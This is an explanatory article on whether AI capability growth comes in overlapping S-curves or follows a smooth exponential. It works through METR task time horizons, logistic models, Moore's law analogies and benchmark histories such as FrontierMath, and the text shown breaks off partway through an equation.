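# Does AI progress come in overlapping S-curves? Benchmarks, task time horizons and the evidence for jumps

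## What does it mean to say that AI progress comes in S-curves, and how is progress measured?

An S-curve, or logistic curve, is a pattern of growth that starts slowly, steepens, and then flattens towards a ceiling. It is often used to describe how a single technique improves. Engineers struggle with it at first, then make rapid gains until the easy ones run out. Some forecasters think that AI progress consists of many such curves, with each skill (programming, say, or mathematics) and each method of building models following its own, and that the overall trend is the sum of these overlapping curves. Progress would then be uneven, speeding up when a new curve steepened and slowing when an old one flattened before the next had steepened. Forecasters who hold this view often also predict that the length of task AI can complete jumps when a new kind of model appears.

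A simpler reading is that progress follows a smooth exponential. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, times skilled people on software tasks and then tests which of those tasks AI models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, found that the length of task the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. New methods may come and go, but on this reading they barely show in the overall trend, and the sensible forecast is that the trend will continue.

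Other people expect the trend to level off, or believe that it has already begun to. They think the growth so far is the early part of one large S-curve, which will flatten once money, electricity, data or good ideas become scarce enough. They can accept every measurement cited by those who expect exponential growth to continue and still disagree with them about the next two years.

It also matters whether a forecaster means a step or a slope change. A step is a one-off rise in the level of a trend, after which the old rate may resume, while a slope change is a lasting change in the rate itself. In November 2026, people disagreed about which of these Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, represented. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi grants that the public models alone could be read as showing a step at Mythos and an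 unchanged rate otherwise, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that reading out.

### The logistic function

The standard formula for an S-curve over time is

f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is the inflection point, the moment at which the curve stops steepening. At t₀ the exponent is zero, so the denominator is 2 and the curve stands at exactly half its ceiling.

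Long before t₀ the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it hardly counts. The formula then reduces to K·e^(r(t − t₀)), which is ordinary exponential growth. This is the main reason the debate is hard to settle from data. When a logistic curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it lies only 10% below the exponential that it resembled at the start. Even at the inflection point, with half of the eventual growth done, it lies below that exponential by a factor of two. METR's confidence interval for a single model often spans a factor of two in each direction, so one measurement taken right at the inflection point could still look like unbroken exponential growth. (A run of several models would be more telling.)

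Estimating an S-curve's ceiling from its early part is unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the organisation's main chart, warns that small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. METR fits an exponential instead and says it has seen no evidence of a slowdown.

### Why benchmark scores have to flatten

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, their curve must flatten as it nears the top, which is called saturation. A flattening benchmark curve is therefore weak evidence that AI is reaching a limit, since it would flatten even if models were improving faster than ever.

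Saturation also makes it hard to compare models from different years. Kwa and colleagues point out that individual benchmarks saturate more and more quickly, and that there was no common scale for comparing GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025. A test easy enough to measure GPT-2's ability is too easy for its successors. Many benchmarks are also biased because their makers removed questions that the best models of the day could already answer, which makes scores start artificially low.

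### The time horizon

METR got around this by rating tasks by how long they take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the working time a skilled human needs, that the model completes with a stated probability, which is 50% unless another is given. The measure has no upper bound in principle, since tasks can always be longer.

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick which of four file names is a shell script. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes a person about nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics processors. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks. It defined each task's length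 as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For some tasks it had no usable human time and relied on estimates. AI agents then tried every task about eight times, and METR marked each attempt as a pass or a fail.

The last stage is to fit a curve to each model's results:

success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how sharply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and it turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, as the definition of h requires.

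Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and β = 0.7. For a four-hour task, log 60 − log 240 is −1.386, using natural logarithms. Multiplying by 0.7 gives −0.970, and σ(−0.970) is about 0.27, so the model should succeed about 27% of the time. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 8 minutes. A model with a "one-hour horizon" would therefore succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 8 minutes or less. Its 80% horizon is about seven times shorter than its 50% horizon, a slightly larger gap than in the original paper, where the models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

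This logistic curve is different from the S-curves in dispute. It shows how one model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, while the disputed S-curves track progress over calendar time, from one generation of models to the next. METR's use of a logistic function is therefore not evidence for or against progress levelling off.

If β stays fixed and the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, METR's formula implies that the success rate on tasks of any one length, such as an hour, follows a logistic curve over time. With β = 0.7, the rate rises from 10% to 90% in a little over five years, or in about three years if the horizon doubles every four months. Steady exponential growth in the horizon therefore produces an S-curve on any benchmark made up of tasks of similar length. This means the common argument from S-shaped benchmark histories does not establish that capability itself grows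 in S-curves. Supporters of the component-curve view need evidence from a scale that has no built-in ceiling.

### What the horizon does and does not measure

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon means an even chance of success on average across tasks of about that length, but the odds vary from task to task. METR looked at how GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025 with a horizon then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

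The human times also come from people who are new to the work. When METR tried the method on repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI results fitted the contractors' times. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's chart overstates what AI can do on real work, using figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the two companies. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustment for faulty tasks and tools, and of about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's chart would give hours for both. This is a serious objection to reading the horizon as a forecast of what AI can do in an office. The horizon can still be used to compare models if the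 error stays roughly constant, but Naam argues that the gap has been growing.

### Reading the chart

METR plots horizons against release dates on a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The gap between one minute and two minutes is as large as the gap between one hour and two hours. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals therefore rises by the same distance in each interval and forms a straight line. If h is the horizon and t is the release date, the line ln h = a + bt is equivalent to the exponential h = e^a × e^(bt), which has a doubling time of (ln 2)/b. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to the 110 minutes that Kwa and colleagues measured for OpenAI's o3, which is a factor of 3,300, or between eleven and twelve doublings.

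The competing interpretations look different on such a chart. Smooth exponential growth is a straight line. A one-off jump shifts the line upwards without changing its slope, a change in the growth rate puts a kink in it, and levelling off bends it towards the horizontal.

The table gives time horizons for ten models that were at or near the frontier when they appeared. GPT-2's value comes from the original paper. The values for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 release in which METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded figures for GPT-3.5 and o1 and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. The central value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from METR's March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions.

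| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | not given |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | not given |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | not given |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
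| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | above 16 hours, no reliable figure | not given |

These values come from different editions of the measurements. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high. The choice of tasks matters more than this correction. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed the task suite. The growth rate seems more robust than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human completion times in several ways, and the doubling time changed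 by less than 10% each time.

The intervals widen near the bottom of the table because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes to estimate its horizon, and the suite contains nothing longer than 30 hours. Only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more have a measured human time. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but any particular set of tasks can only measure them up to a certain length, and the models had reached that limit for this set.

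Mythos was still the latest entry at the start of September. On 20 November, METR published a revised assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The revision includes new tasks that are much longer or more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The table above describes the older suite, and its values should not be combined with those from the new one.

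A straight line on a log axis is a natural picture of steady progress only if each doubling of task length is about equally hard for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for the AI. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 is near the start of that flat range and o1 is just past its end, so some of the apparent leap between them may come from the time scale used to measure it.

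The research organisation Epoch AI has a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a single capability score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. According to Naam, a gain of about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has measured.

### Four meanings of "new architecture"

The claim that time horizons jump with each new kind of model is testable only if "new kind" is clearly defined. People in this debate often say "new architecture", but they use the phrase for at least four different changes.

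In the strict sense, architecture is the design of the neural network, meaning what the layers compute and how they connect. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is an architecture, and GPT-2 already used it. Developers can change how they train a model without changing its architecture. They first pretrain a language model by having it predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then adjust it in post-training. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

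The same trained network can also do better by using more computation at answer time, either to write a longer chain of thought (intermediate reasoning before the answer) or to make several attempts at a problem. Finally, performance depends on the surrounding software, or scaffold, which gives a model tools such as a command line and feeds the results back to it. METR always tests a model together with a scaffold. When it ran the same older task suite in two software environments, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes in one to 78 in the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Those differences lie within the confidence intervals, but they are large enough that a small "jump" between two models could come from the software around them.

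Reasoning models, of which o1 was OpenAI's first, combine a change in training method with more computation at answer time. They do not require a new network design. Pretraining figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 suggest this distinction matters a good deal. The figures track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text, before any post-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored much the same, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Over the same period, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose about a hundredfold, from 3.5 minutes to roughly six hours. The six-hour figure is inferred from Lee's report that Claude Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon was double the estimate for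 GPT-5.2.

The perplexity comparison may be distorted because OpenAI changed how it splits text into units between GPT-4 and later models, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen text was small. Perplexity also would not reflect a new network design that made models cheaper to run but no better at prediction. Still, if the figures are even roughly right, better pretraining contributed little to the largest rise in OpenAI's horizons so far. A forecaster who expects the next jump to come from a new architecture in the strict sense would then need to show that network design contributed to that rise before using it as a precedent.

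## How can a series of S-curves produce exponential growth, steps or a plateau?

If every skill and method follows its own S-curve, the overall trend on a logarithmic chart could be a straight line, a staircase, an acceleration or a steady slowdown. Its shape depends on whether the curves add or multiply, how large each one is, and how often a new one begins.

Computing offers familiar examples of long exponential trends made of S-curves. *The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes how the storage density of hard drives roughly doubled every year for two and a half decades, through five successive technologies that each followed an S-curve. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) turns this pattern into a general law, in which a method delivers exponential growth until it is exhausted and a new one takes over. Kurzweil counts integrated circuits as the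 fifth such technology in computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. However, a series of S-curves produces a steady exponential only under rather special conditions.

### Adding curves

The simplest assumption is that each method adds its own contribution to a total:

S(t) = K₁σ((t − t₁)/w) + K₂σ((t − t₂)/w) + …

Here σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1, as in METR's formula. Curve i has a ceiling Kᵢ and an inflection point tᵢ, and the width w sets how gradual the rise is.

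If all the ceilings are equal and new curves arrive at regular intervals, the total grows linearly, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 as each curve finishes. On a log chart the line gets steadily flatter, because the first doubling takes one new curve, the second takes two and the third takes four.

For exponential growth, the ceilings have to rise by a constant factor and new curves have to arrive at regular intervals. With ceilings of 1, 8, 64 and 512 and a new curve every 21 months, the total grows about eightfold every 21 months, which is one doubling every seven months on average. The newest curve then makes up about seven-eighths of the total once it is complete, so each method has to contribute about seven times as much as all its predecessors combined. It must also climb faster than the existing trend, or it would never catch up. If the transitions are short and one curve comes a year late, the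 total barely grows for a year.

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted a sum of S-curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950. They found three waves, with ceilings of about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems and midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. The ceiling rose about fourfold from the first wave to the second and 26-fold from the second to the third. They expect the current wave to fade around 2035–2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough starts another.

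That forecast is weaker than the close fit suggests. A count of systems measures activity more than ability, and any finite sum of logistic curves must level off. The data also stop in 2023, before the estimated midpoint of the third wave, so its ceiling is extrapolated from the first half of a curve. Jin and colleagues compared several formulas using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. Their three waves scored 168.6, far better than a simple exponential at 443.7. But a log-periodic power law fitted about equally well, at 168.9. That formula comes from the study of financial bubbles, where it usually describes growth that accelerates towards a critical date rather than levelling off.

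### Multiplying curves

Addition suits a count of systems better than it suits a time horizon. Developers usually apply several methods to the same model, so that training in reasoning, for example, builds on whatever pretraining has already provided. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, therefore multiply the curves. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns the product

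f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

where x is time, k is the number of curves, and α, which must be at least 2, is the gap between one inflection point and the next. They prove that the product goes through three phases:

- When x ≤ 0, no curve has reached its inflection point. Then f(x) lies between C·e^(kx)/5 and C·e^(kx), where C = e^(−αk(k+1)/2). All k curves are still growing exponentially, and their growth rates add up to k.
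- When x lies between jα and (j + 1)α, for j from 0 to k − 1, the function is at least (1/20)·exp(−(α/2)(k − j + 1)(k − j)) and at most exp(−(α/2)(k − j − 1)(k − j)). Ge and colleagues summarise this as f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).
- When x ≥ kα, every curve has passed its inflection point. Then f(x) lies between 1/4 and 1, so at most a fourfold gain remains.

Proportional growth slows throughout the middle phase, although Ge and colleagues' name for it, "squared exponential growth", suggests acceleration. The squared term has a minus sign, so the logarithm of f follows a parabola that opens downwards and peaks at the last inflection point.

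With three curves whose inflection points are at 4, 8 and 12, the growth rate, which is the slope on a log chart, starts at about 3. As each curve flattens, it stops contributing to growth, so the rate falls to 2 midway between the first two inflection points, to 1 midway between the second and third, and then towards zero. The doubling time rises from 0.23 units of time to 0.35 and then 0.69, and continues to lengthen without limit.

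This does not depend on even spacing. For any logistic curve,

ln σ(x) = −ln(1 + e^(−x))

The slope of this function is 1 − σ(x), which starts near 1 and falls throughout. Its second derivative, −σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), is always negative, so the logarithm of a logistic curve is concave, meaning that it bends downwards everywhere. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and a sum of concave functions is also concave. A plain product of rising logistic curves can therefore only slow down on a log axis, whatever the number of curves or their ceilings, widths and arrival dates.

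This is a problem if AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, on three of four capability metrics.

A plain product gives implausible results for methods that nobody has invented yet. Long before its inflection point, each factor is close to zero and growing exponentially. An uninvented method would therefore hold capability down to almost nothing, yet its growth would improve AI every year. This makes little sense for reasoning training in 2019, for example. A method that does not exist yet should leave the horizon unchanged, so its factor should be 1.

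The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data, and from which they infer that growth may soon level off, does have this property:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training, so the bracket equals 1 for those models. To simplify the proof, Ge and colleagues dropped many of the parameters, along with the 1. Their theorem therefore applies to a different model from the one they fitted, and only the fitted model can accelerate.

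The theorem establishes that growth ends after the last of k curves, but it doesn't give any dates, and k could be two or twenty. Ge and colleagues say that continued exponential growth is plausible and that new breakthroughs could sustain it. They also acknowledge that validating the assumption that the components multiply will take substantial work.

### Multipliers that start at 1

Keeping the 1 for every method gives

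ln h(t) = ln h₀ + ln(1 + γ₁σ((t − t₁)/w₁)) + ln(1 + γ₂σ((t − t₂)/w₂)) + …

where h₀ is the horizon before any of the methods arrive. Each method multiplies the horizon by about 1 at first and by 1 + γᵢ in the end.

On a log chart, an ordinary logistic curve loses its S-shape and instead rises in a nearly straight line before flattening, as Burg and Ausubel (2021) point out in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*. A multiplier that starts at 1 keeps its S-shape, going from flat to steep to flat again, so the trend can bend upwards when a new method takes off.

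Suppose γ is 7 for every method, a value chosen for easy arithmetic and not taken from data. Each method then multiplies the horizon by up to 8, which is three doublings. If a new method arrives every 21 months, the average doubling time is 21/3 = 7 months, the same as METR's original long-run estimate. If one arrives every 12 months, the average doubling time is 4 months.

The multipliers could also explain why the ceilings in a sum would grow. If each method multiplies the horizon by eight as it matures, three successive methods take it from 1 to 8 to 64 to 512. They add 7, then 56, then 448, so each adds eight times as much as the one before. Exponential growth then requires only that new methods keep arriving at the same pace and with the same strength. That is still a demanding condition, but it is more plausible than requiring every invention to add far more than all earlier ones for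 some unrelated reason.

### Why a smooth trend does not rule out S-curves

The total looks smoother when each method takes longer to mature relative to the gap between methods. With γ = 7, a method needs about 4.7 times w to go from 10% to 90% of its rise on the log axis. That is under six months if w is 0.1 year. If w is 0.6 year, it is 34 months, much longer than the 21-month gap, so each method is still improving when the next ones take off.

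The table shows both cases over one 21-month cycle in a long series of identical methods. The cycle starts midway between the steepest points of two successive methods' curves. Values are multiples of the starting horizon, and the last column shows a plain exponential that doubles every seven months.

| Months | w = 0.1 year | w = 0.6 year | Plain exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
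| 3 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 6 | 1.06 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 9 | 1.64 | 2.43 | 2.44 |
| 12 | 4.87 | 3.29 | 3.28 |
| 15 | 7.56 | 4.43 | 4.42 |
| 18 | 7.96 | 5.96 | 5.94 |
| 21 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

With w = 0.1 the trend is a staircase. A doubling time calculated only from months 6 to 15 would be about three months, while one calculated from the following twelve months would be more than six years. Both would be far from the average of seven months, although the underlying process had not changed.

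With w = 0.6, the doubling time stays between 6.9 and 7.1 months. No existing test of AI could detect a variation that small, so a smooth exponential is compatible with component S-curves if they overlap enough.

A smooth trend is some evidence against large, abrupt and widely spaced curves, but this evidence is limited. Even the staircase in the table stays within a factor of 1.8 of the plain exponential, a gap that could easily go undetected in a single METR measurement. A dense run of releases should show the flat stretches, though.

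The same flexibility is a weakness of the component-curve view. Its supporters can always explain a smooth trend by assuming wider curves, but the view then predicts the same thing as a plain exponential for as long as new methods keep coming. To make a different prediction, they have to specify in advance how large the next curve will be, when it will arrive or how quickly it will mature.

The exponential growth described by Moore's law may be made up of steps. The law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Burg and Ausubel looked instead at the number per square millimetre, using the densest chip of each year from Fairchild and Intel between 1959 and 2013. They fitted S-curves on a log axis, so the curves' effects multiply, and identified six waves. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at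 least three. A tenfold rise every nine years is a doubling every 33 months. They found the same rate by fitting an exponential to the period from 1973.

On a version of the AIC corrected for small samples, the six-wave model scored best, at −46, against −40 for two waves and −26 for an exponential with one change of rate. This score includes a penalty for the six-wave model's many extra parameters. But the algorithm that supplied the initial estimates searched for steep rises followed by several nearly flat years, so it was likely to find steps. Burg and Ausubel's result shows that a decades-long exponential can contain real pauses, though it is weaker evidence that there were exactly six waves.

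### When growth accelerates

Real methods are unlikely to arrive at regular intervals or be equally strong. If two came close together, or one was unusually powerful, the trend would show a step. For the slope to change, there must be a lasting shift in how often methods arrive or how strong they are. For example, the doubling time would fall from seven months to four if the gap between methods shortened from 21 months to 12, or if the gap stayed at 21 months but each method multiplied the time horizon by 38 instead of 8. The time horizon alone is not enough to tell which of these has happened.

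A slow step can also look like a change in slope. With w = 0.6 year, a single method that eventually multiplied the horizon by 64 would take more than three years to go from 10% to 90% of its rise on the log axis. DNA sequencing may be an example. According to Muir and colleagues, its cost fell roughly in line with Moore's law until 2008. Then new sequencing technologies arrived, and the cost of a personal genome dropped from $340,000 in 2008 to $4,200 in 2015, halving about every 13 months. Muir and colleagues describe this as a new regime for costs, but one very large improvement spread over seven years would have produced much the same figures.

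Some writers expect the gaps between methods to keep shrinking. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the time between major changes of method was halving every decade. At that rate, if each new method brought the same proportional gain, a seven-month doubling time would fall to three and a half months over ten years.

*Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* discusses a more extreme idea, the "logistic escalation" proposed by Coren in 1998, in which each S-curve is shorter and steeper than the last and the series ends in a singularity. If the gap between methods shrank from 21 months to 12 and kept shrinking in the same proportion, an infinite number of methods would have to arrive within about four years, so the pattern would have to break down before then. The same work also predicts that innovations will vary in size and in how fast they spread, causing almost random-looking fluctuations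 around an accelerating trend. Such irregular acceleration needs multipliers that start at 1 (or a sum with growing ceilings), uneven gaps or strengths, and a supply of methods that improves over time. With only the first two, growth would be irregular but would not accelerate in the long run.

### When the next method does not come

Any finite series of S-curves eventually flattens. A series can also level off gradually if later methods are weaker or arrive further apart. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, notes that one large S-curve can be broken down into a series of smaller ones. Burg and Ausubel applied this idea to transistor density by fitting a single logistic curve to the inflection points of their six waves. The curve implied that density would stop growing after one or two more waves, though they call the exercise a "speculative leap".

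A series of S-curves can stop for reasons that aren't purely technical. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the air speed record, which rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when the last generation had reached its limit and there was too little economic or regulatory will to develop a successor.

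If AI methods overlap as much as in the w = 0.6 example, a missing successor would be hard to notice at first. When the last method is improving fastest, the doubling time is about 8 months instead of 7, and the horizon is only 12% below the old trend. A year later, the doubling time is 16 months and the old trend is 1.7 times the actual horizon, a gap that could still fall within the confidence interval for a single model. After two years, the plateau is obvious because a doubling takes almost five years.

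## Do separate AI skills follow S-curves of their own?

The component-curve view assumes that AI capability is made up of separate skills, each with its own S-curve. Recent benchmark histories seem to support this. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, the hardest of which would take a specialist several days. In July 2025 the best score was 6.3%, from OpenAI's o4-mini, and most leading models scored zero (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). By January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31% (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*). In May, AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system that coordinates several AI agents, scored 48%, according to an unsigned wiki page, AgentWiki's *Frontier Math*.

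Epoch AI then released a corrected set of problems, and in June Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September and later solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, rose similarly, from about 3% in May 2025 to a reported 95% in September 2026.

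### How much of the S-shape comes from the test?

The FrontierMath scores are not all directly comparable. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) to work with, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. AI co-mathematician's 48% also owes a lot to the software around the model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 19% by itself. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems, but this doesn't seem to have inflated its scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't.

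The scores on the original problems still fit a logistic curve reasonably well. On such a curve, the odds of success (problems solved divided by problems missed) grow at a constant rate. The odds rose nearly fourteenfold in ten months, from 3:45 in July 2025 to 23:25 in May 2026. Constant growth would have given a score of 24% in January, and the actual score was 31%. With only 48 problems, that seven-point gap is about one standard error.

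The same growth would have given only about 72% by September, far short of GPT-6 Astra's score. The corrections may explain part of the difference. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected twelve of the 50 original problems and removed seven. If no model could have earned credit on any of those 19, the highest possible score on the old set was 62%, and 48% was already more than three-quarters of that maximum. This is the extreme case, because models sometimes give the expected answer to a faulty question. Still, errors in a benchmark can hold scores down until they are fixed, so that progress appears to level off and then jump.

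The spread of difficulty among the problems also affects the curve. Suppose a model's mathematical ability grows steadily and it solves each problem once its ability exceeds the problem's difficulty. If most problems are of medium difficulty, with a few easy and a few very hard, the score follows an S-curve. If the difficulties are evenly spread, the score rises in a straight line to 100%. If they fall into two clusters, the score follows two S-curves with a pause between them, even though the model's ability grows steadily throughout.

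Real models don't always solve the same problems from one run to the next. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. This randomness smooths the curve further.

Benchmark scores may not need an S-curve to describe them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared an S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% as ways of relating a model's score to its underlying ability. The two did about equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation in scores.

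A skill that stalled well below 100% on sound questions while other skills kept improving would be better evidence for a separate curve. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2 show no such stall. They rose over much the same period, as one would expect if a common improvement were driving both.

### Skills learned one at a time

The clearest theory of separate skills is about model size, not calendar time. As developers make a language model larger, its average error in predicting text falls smoothly, following a power law. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this decline could be the sum of many sudden gains. It assumes that prediction depends on many discrete skills, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. In this theory, larger models learn more quanta, starting with the most useful.

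The theory also assumes that the k-th most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant. After a model has learned n skills, the error it could still remove is proportional to the total frequency of the skills it lacks:

error(n) ∝ Σ k^(−(α+1)) over all k > n, which is approximately n^(−α)/α

If α = 1, a model with the 10 most useful skills lacks the skill it needs 5.8% of the time. With 20 skills this falls to 3.0%, and with 40 to 1.5%, so the error roughly halves each time the number of skills doubles. If the number of skills is proportional to the size of the model, the error follows a power law in size, even though the model acquired each skill in a single step.

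Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem made up of many small tasks, some far more common than others. Average error fell smoothly even though error on each task fell abruptly. The evidence from real language models was weaker. As models grew, error dropped sharply on some pieces of text but gradually on others, which the researchers attributed to those pieces drawing on several skills at once.

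The total is smooth here because it combines many small skills, not because wide curves overlap, as in the previous section. Thousands of tiny steps would produce no noticeable jump in the overall trend, so the theory is hard to reconcile with forecasts of visible jumps. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) later worked out an exactly solvable version of the artificial problem. But a theory of prediction error covers only part of recent progress if, as OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest, most of that progress came from post-training.

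A related dispute began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defined "emergent abilities" as those that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored near zero or at chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often created the jump. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all of them are right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time will get the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 35%, and at 99% to 90%. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the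 jumps they examined became smooth.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their prediction error instead of their size. On several tasks, performance stayed at the level of random guessing until the error fell below a threshold, even with scoring that allowed for gradual improvement. All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. To someone who needs correct sums, the ability would seem to arrive suddenly, even if accuracy on individual digits had improved gradually.

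### One ability or many?

AI has gained skills one after another. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) points out that AI could not write working code until 2021 and could not do so autonomously until 2025. Separate S-curves would produce this pattern, but so would a single ability rising past successive levels of difficulty.

The single-ability reading is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gave each model one number for its ability and each benchmark two numbers, for its difficulty and its slope:

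score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

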